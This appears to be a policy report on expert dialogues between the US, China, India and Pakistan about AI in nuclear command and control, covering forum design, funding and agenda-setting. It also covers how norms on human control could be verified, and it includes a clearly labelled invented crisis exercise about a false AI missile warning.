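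Chinese and Pakistani experts already have forums where they can exchange views. The proceedings of a conference published by CISS (2025), a Pakistani institute with the same initials as Tsinghua's centre, list a Chinese arms control researcher and an adviser to the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons in the same session on emerging technologies. The researcher, He Miao, spoke about confidence-building measures. Experts from He Miao's association in China sat in on the official talks with India in 2015, so there may already be people who could link China's discussions with Pakistan to those with India.

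### The closest thing to a dialogue

The known contact closest to such talks involves Ravindra Singh Panwar, a retired Indian lieutenant general who served in the army's signals corps and now works on AI. In September 2026 he said he had taken part in Track 2 diplomacy for four years. He meets Chinese counterparts online every four to six weeks and in person at least twice a year, according to People's Daily Online's *Indian experts highlight AI, maritime cooperation with China* (2026).

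Panwar also discussed AI governance, including nuclear risks, at the Xiangshan Forum, but those talks were multilateral, with Chinese, American and other delegations. The article does not name the organiser of his regular meetings or say whether they cover nuclear weapons, so those meetings can't be counted as an India-China dialogue on the subject.

All three Indian defence attachés attended the same forum for the first time in recent years. Because they are serving officers, they could have brought a Track 2 conversation close to Track 1.5 in a private meeting.

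Panwar's group meets far more often than the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. If its members have not yet discussed nuclear command, they could add it to the agenda without asking either government to announce a new dialogue.

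## How could the talks be organised and their norms checked?

Talks on AI and nuclear weapons would probably work best in a small forum of their own, where participants could discuss cyber attacks and satellites without having to settle those issues before agreeing on AI. Checking whether governments follow the resulting norms is harder, because no government will let a rival inspect the software in its nuclear command network. Published doctrine, exchanges on testing, joint exercises and research on verification could each provide some evidence, but none could prove that a government was following the norms.

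### A separate forum or an existing one?

In *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Rand (2024) argued for a separate forum. Diplomats preparing to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty that summer had been calling for more discussion of AI, hoping that a shared worry would help them cooperate. Rand thought this could instead make cooperation harder, because states might tie AI to their existing quarrels. Russia, for example, had refused arms control talks with the United States during the war in Ukraine, arguing that it could not separate issues that affect strategic stability. A state might likewise refuse to discuss AI in nuclear command until its rival gave up weapons that threatened its second-strike forces, leaving both problems unsolved. Rand proposed a dedicated group, modelled on the UN's expert group on autonomous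 weapons, that could later pass its findings to the official forums.

Many experts in the P5 talks of June 2024 argued instead that AI in nuclear command had to be discussed together with cyber and space threats. Chinese officials have also wanted a wide agenda. In January 2022 Fu Cong, then head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said the P5 should discuss outer space, missile defence and "even AI", according to The Japan Times (2022). A wide agenda would suit Beijing, which has complained about American missile defence for decades.

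The P5 experts are right about how a crisis might start, since a cyber attack on a satellite could cause a false AI warning. Rand's worry is about bargaining. An organiser could address both concerns by letting scenarios include a damaged satellite but barring participants from demanding concessions on missile defence in return for a rule on AI. Experts have no concessions to trade, so they should find this easier than diplomats do.

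*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), calls a dedicated forum "not realistic" while relations are so poor and countries' AI capabilities so unequal. It proposes developing ideas in existing forums, such as the REAIM summits on military AI. But it predates the 2026 REAIM declaration, which the United States and China both declined to join.

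Larger forums also bring more objections. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons questioned a sentence on human control in a 2023 US-led declaration on military AI. The officials feared the sentence would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate, and the United States dropped it.

The SIPRI objection applies most strongly to a new forum for governments. Two dozen experts can meet without a UN mandate or an agreed name. India and China have an extra reason to start new talks, because the P5 format excludes India.

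### Who should attend?

The group needs retired commanders who have handled missile warnings and can explain how a staff treats them, diplomats who have negotiated agreements and know which words their governments will accept, and engineers who build AI and can tell the others when a proposal is technically impossible. Rand wants technical experts to take part and officials to learn the basics before they discuss AI in closed meetings.

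It is harder to decide whether to include AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the US government should work closely with leading AI developers on its talks with China, because they know their products best and could help prevent accidental disclosures. It also warns that these companies have their own interests. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, says more bluntly that the people who run and profit from them cannot be counted on. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for nuclear restraint. A reasonable compromise would be to invite company engineers to explain how models fail, but leave them out of drafting the norms.

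Any of these people could reveal too much. According to *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), someone in talks on advanced AI might disclose a secret deliberately to build trust, or by accident, for example while describing what research their country is funding. The organisers could agree in advance on a list of subjects that are off limits, and use only public or invented examples.

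The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) talks on preventing unintended nuclear use come close to the right mix of participants. The American team that went to Beijing in November 2026 included Paul Dean, who as a State Department official had publicly asked China to promise human control, and Rebecca Hersman of GovAI, which studies AI governance. NTI says everyone took part in a personal capacity and compared views on how AI might create new nuclear risks.

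These talks are harder to classify. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) lists current Chinese officials among the participants in the previous round, but describes a plan to raise the talks to Track 1.5. If those officials attended in a private capacity, the talks were already Track 1.5.

### Who pays, and what do they publish?

The older nuclear talks cost the Pentagon roughly $230,000 a meeting. Government funding can bring good access to officials, but the government can also withdraw the money, as the Pentagon eventually did.

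Foundations pay for much of the current work. Carnegie Corporation of New York, which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment, awarded $3.2 million in September 2025 for projects on emerging technologies and their risks. Longview Philanthropy supports the work described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2*. The Future of Life Institute is one of the Normandy initiative's funders and also paid for a Federation of American Scientists workshop on AI and nuclear weapons (FAS 2026). Germany's foreign ministry funded the SIPRI report.

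A funder's views can make participants suspicious. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against dangerous AI, so an officer who thinks AI would make early warning safer might expect a biased agenda. Several funders would be better than one, and each team could pay for its own travel. American money would be especially awkward for India-China talks, because some Chinese experts already worry about India's ties with the United States.

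The organisers should publish something after each meeting, if only so that researchers can later trace ideas from the talks into government policy. The synopsis of the 2025 Beijing talks is a good model. It lists what participants agreed on without attributing remarks to anyone. The Normandy summaries are harder to use because they mix widely shared views with individual proposals.

### What should they discuss first?

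Experts disagree about where to start. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers military AI the most tractable subject for the United States and China, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. Tsinghua CISS would begin with misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state actors. RAND suggests narrow technical subjects, such as using AI to analyse satellite images for arms control, and would leave nuclear command for later. In December 2025 American and Chinese experts met in Vienna to discuss an even less sensitive subject, civilian nuclear power, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026).

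Easy subjects help participants get to know each other, but they could fill several years of meetings while militaries buy AI. A better first topic seems to be how a staff should question an AI warning, since participants can discuss it without describing a real system.

Su and colleagues offer several options for what could follow:

- Identify which features of AI systems nuclear-armed states find destabilising, and where in nuclear command each would matter.
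- Write rules of behaviour for AI-enabled forces, modelled on the American-Soviet agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities.
- Ban autonomous systems that carry nuclear weapons.
- Develop common standards for safety and performance.

The first option requires no concessions, so it suits an early meeting. The ban could require much larger concessions than it appears to. No state is thought to operate such a system yet, but Su and colleagues say the ban might have to include every autonomous platform able to carry nuclear weapons, even one that a military calls conventional.

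A project announced in November 2026 by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, could help organisers choose. It will look for measures that could work in the short or long term, considering what Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept and what other nuclear powers think. Considering different American leaders is useful because a proposal that only one administration would support may not survive the next election.

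The project described in the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* starts from the technical risks. The network will work with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to list specific policies that could limit the harm from AI in nuclear operations. Tabletop exercises will then test the policies for the United States, and experts on other nuclear-armed states will consider whether they would work elsewhere. This order risks leaving Chinese or Indian experts to comment on a finished list designed for the American system. An organiser could give them the draft earlier and let them add their own items.

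### Getting results to officials

Participants would need to get their proposals to officials who can act on them. Baptista and Chen report that the Chinese Foreign Ministry department that handles nuclear arms control is also formally responsible for AI. The United States has no equivalent department and divides the subject among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and others. American participants would therefore have to brief several offices, as well as the Treasury, which leads the official AI dialogue.

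IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes official talks divided into subgroups, each led by named agencies. If the governments adopted this structure, experts would at least know which agencies to send a draft to. In the meantime, a Track 1.5 organiser could invite the officials who would write the policy and give them a page of text they could use.

### Checking what nobody can inspect

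*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes two main kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In arms control, states check whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. A norm on AI in nuclear command would need the second kind. Panda and McKeon write that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though there are also technical limits.

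Software is also very hard to verify for technical reasons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Software has no comparable physical signature. A military could show inspectors one version and install another hours later, and even experts with full access cannot yet reliably predict how a neural network will behave.

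More access could also do harm. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections could catch cheating but also allowed spying. The governments did not resolve their disagreement, and their treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Inspecting warning software would carry the same risk of spying.

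That leaves indirect evidence.

| Method | What it would reveal | What it would leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | What a government promises, and when the wording changes | Whether the command network follows the promise |
| Exchanges on testing | Whether the other side understands how AI fails | Real test results, and whether commanders act on them |
| Joint exercises | What participants check first, and which messages they would believe | Real procedures, and what leaders would do |
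| Verification research | Which claims about software a rival might one day be able to confirm | Any system outside the agreed hardware |

**Published doctrine** is the least demanding check. For the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia reported that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. The United States renewed its promise to keep a human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions. But in March the head of STRATCOM told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data. Kimball cites all these statements. They are compatible, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether anyone checks what the AI leaves out. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of experts, who could at least ask whether anyone does.

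**Exchanges on testing** could start from a questionnaire, such as the European Leadership Network's self-assessment framework for the risks that new technologies bring to nuclear decisions. Governments could compare the questions they ask without sharing the answers.

They could also discuss how much testing is enough. Suppose a military wants 95 per cent confidence that its software mistakes fewer than 1 harmless event in 10,000 for an attack. It would need about 30,000 harmless events without a mistake, because

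0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

At 1,000 events a year, collecting enough real data would take 30 years, so the military would have to rely on simulated events. Experts from rival countries could usefully discuss how to make these realistic, but each side would still have to trust the other's account of its results.

**Joint exercises** show how people think, which matters because a norm on human control depends on what people do with a machine's output. Their main limitation is that participants can behave better in a conference room than their colleagues would in a command post.

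**Verification research** is furthest from practical use. Daley discusses two ways to check limits on advanced AI: monitoring the computing power that companies use to train large models, and building chips that can prove how someone has used them without revealing the details. Monitoring computing power would probably miss most nuclear warning software, because a model that recognises missile plumes can be quite small. The chips might one day confirm that a warning centre was running the same program that had passed an agreed test. No military is likely to allow such a chip into its real warning system soon, so researchers would have to begin with a mock system.

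In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which set a precedent for working on verification together. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange among verification experts for AI.

Fail-safe reviews provide even less evidence. Participants in the 2025 Beijing talks agreed that such reviews need no verification and that governments need not share the results. Governments could at least announce that they had done a review and that it had covered AI.

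All these methods could also miss AI outside the command network, in the conventional sensors and intelligence systems that Shanahan wants leaders to examine too.

### An invented two-day exercise

The following exercise, including its findings, is invented for illustration. Twelve Americans and twelve Chinese, including a few serving officials, play through a crisis between two fictional nuclear-armed countries, Arden and Belmar.

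Belmar announces a satellite launch for Monday, then postpones it to Tuesday but forgets to correct the notice. Two minutes after lift-off, Arden's AI warning tool reports a missile attack with 90 per cent confidence. The tool has never processed data from this type of rocket. Infrared satellites have detected the hot plume, but the radars that could show the rocket heading for orbit will not detect it for another six minutes.

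On the first day, an American team and a Chinese team play Arden's warning staff in separate rooms. Each team may ask for three of six things: the separate sensor readings, Belmar's launch notices, the tool's test record, the number of rockets detected, news of Belmar's leaders, or a phone call to Belmar. The organisers record what each team requests first and when it alerts Arden's leader.

The teams play several rounds, and in one of them the rocket really is a missile. Without that round, people at a meeting about AI errors would quickly learn to ignore the tool, and the exercise would reveal very little.

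On the second day, mixed teams play Belmar and write a message explaining the launch. They exchange messages, decide which one they would believe, and draft a rule to prevent the same mistake.

| | American participants | Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Public information about how infrared and radar data support each other, and lessons from the 1979 false alarm | In general terms, who would have to approve a reply to a foreign government |
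| Keep secret | Real alarm thresholds and gaps in sensor coverage | Real alarm thresholds and gaps in sensor coverage |
| Learn | The Chinese team would not answer a call until its leaders had agreed what to say, so a message must make sense without a reply | The American team would alert the leader before the radars reported, so an uncorrected launch notice is more dangerous than it seemed |
| Report home | The draft rule and message, to the White House, State Department and Pentagon | The draft rule and message, to the Foreign Ministry's arms control department and military contacts |

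The draft rule might require governments to correct a launch notice as soon as the date changes, and warning software to show each sensor's reading separately from the AI's overall score. A rival could check the first requirement by comparing notices with launches, but it could not check the second, which might do more to prevent a mistake. The organisers should tell both governments about this difference, so that neither takes a record of punctual notices as proof of how the other's software works.

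Indian and Chinese experts could do the same exercise. Using fictional countries would avoid the dispute over India's nuclear status, but the organisers would have to shorten the timetable because missiles fired between neighbours can arrive much sooner.
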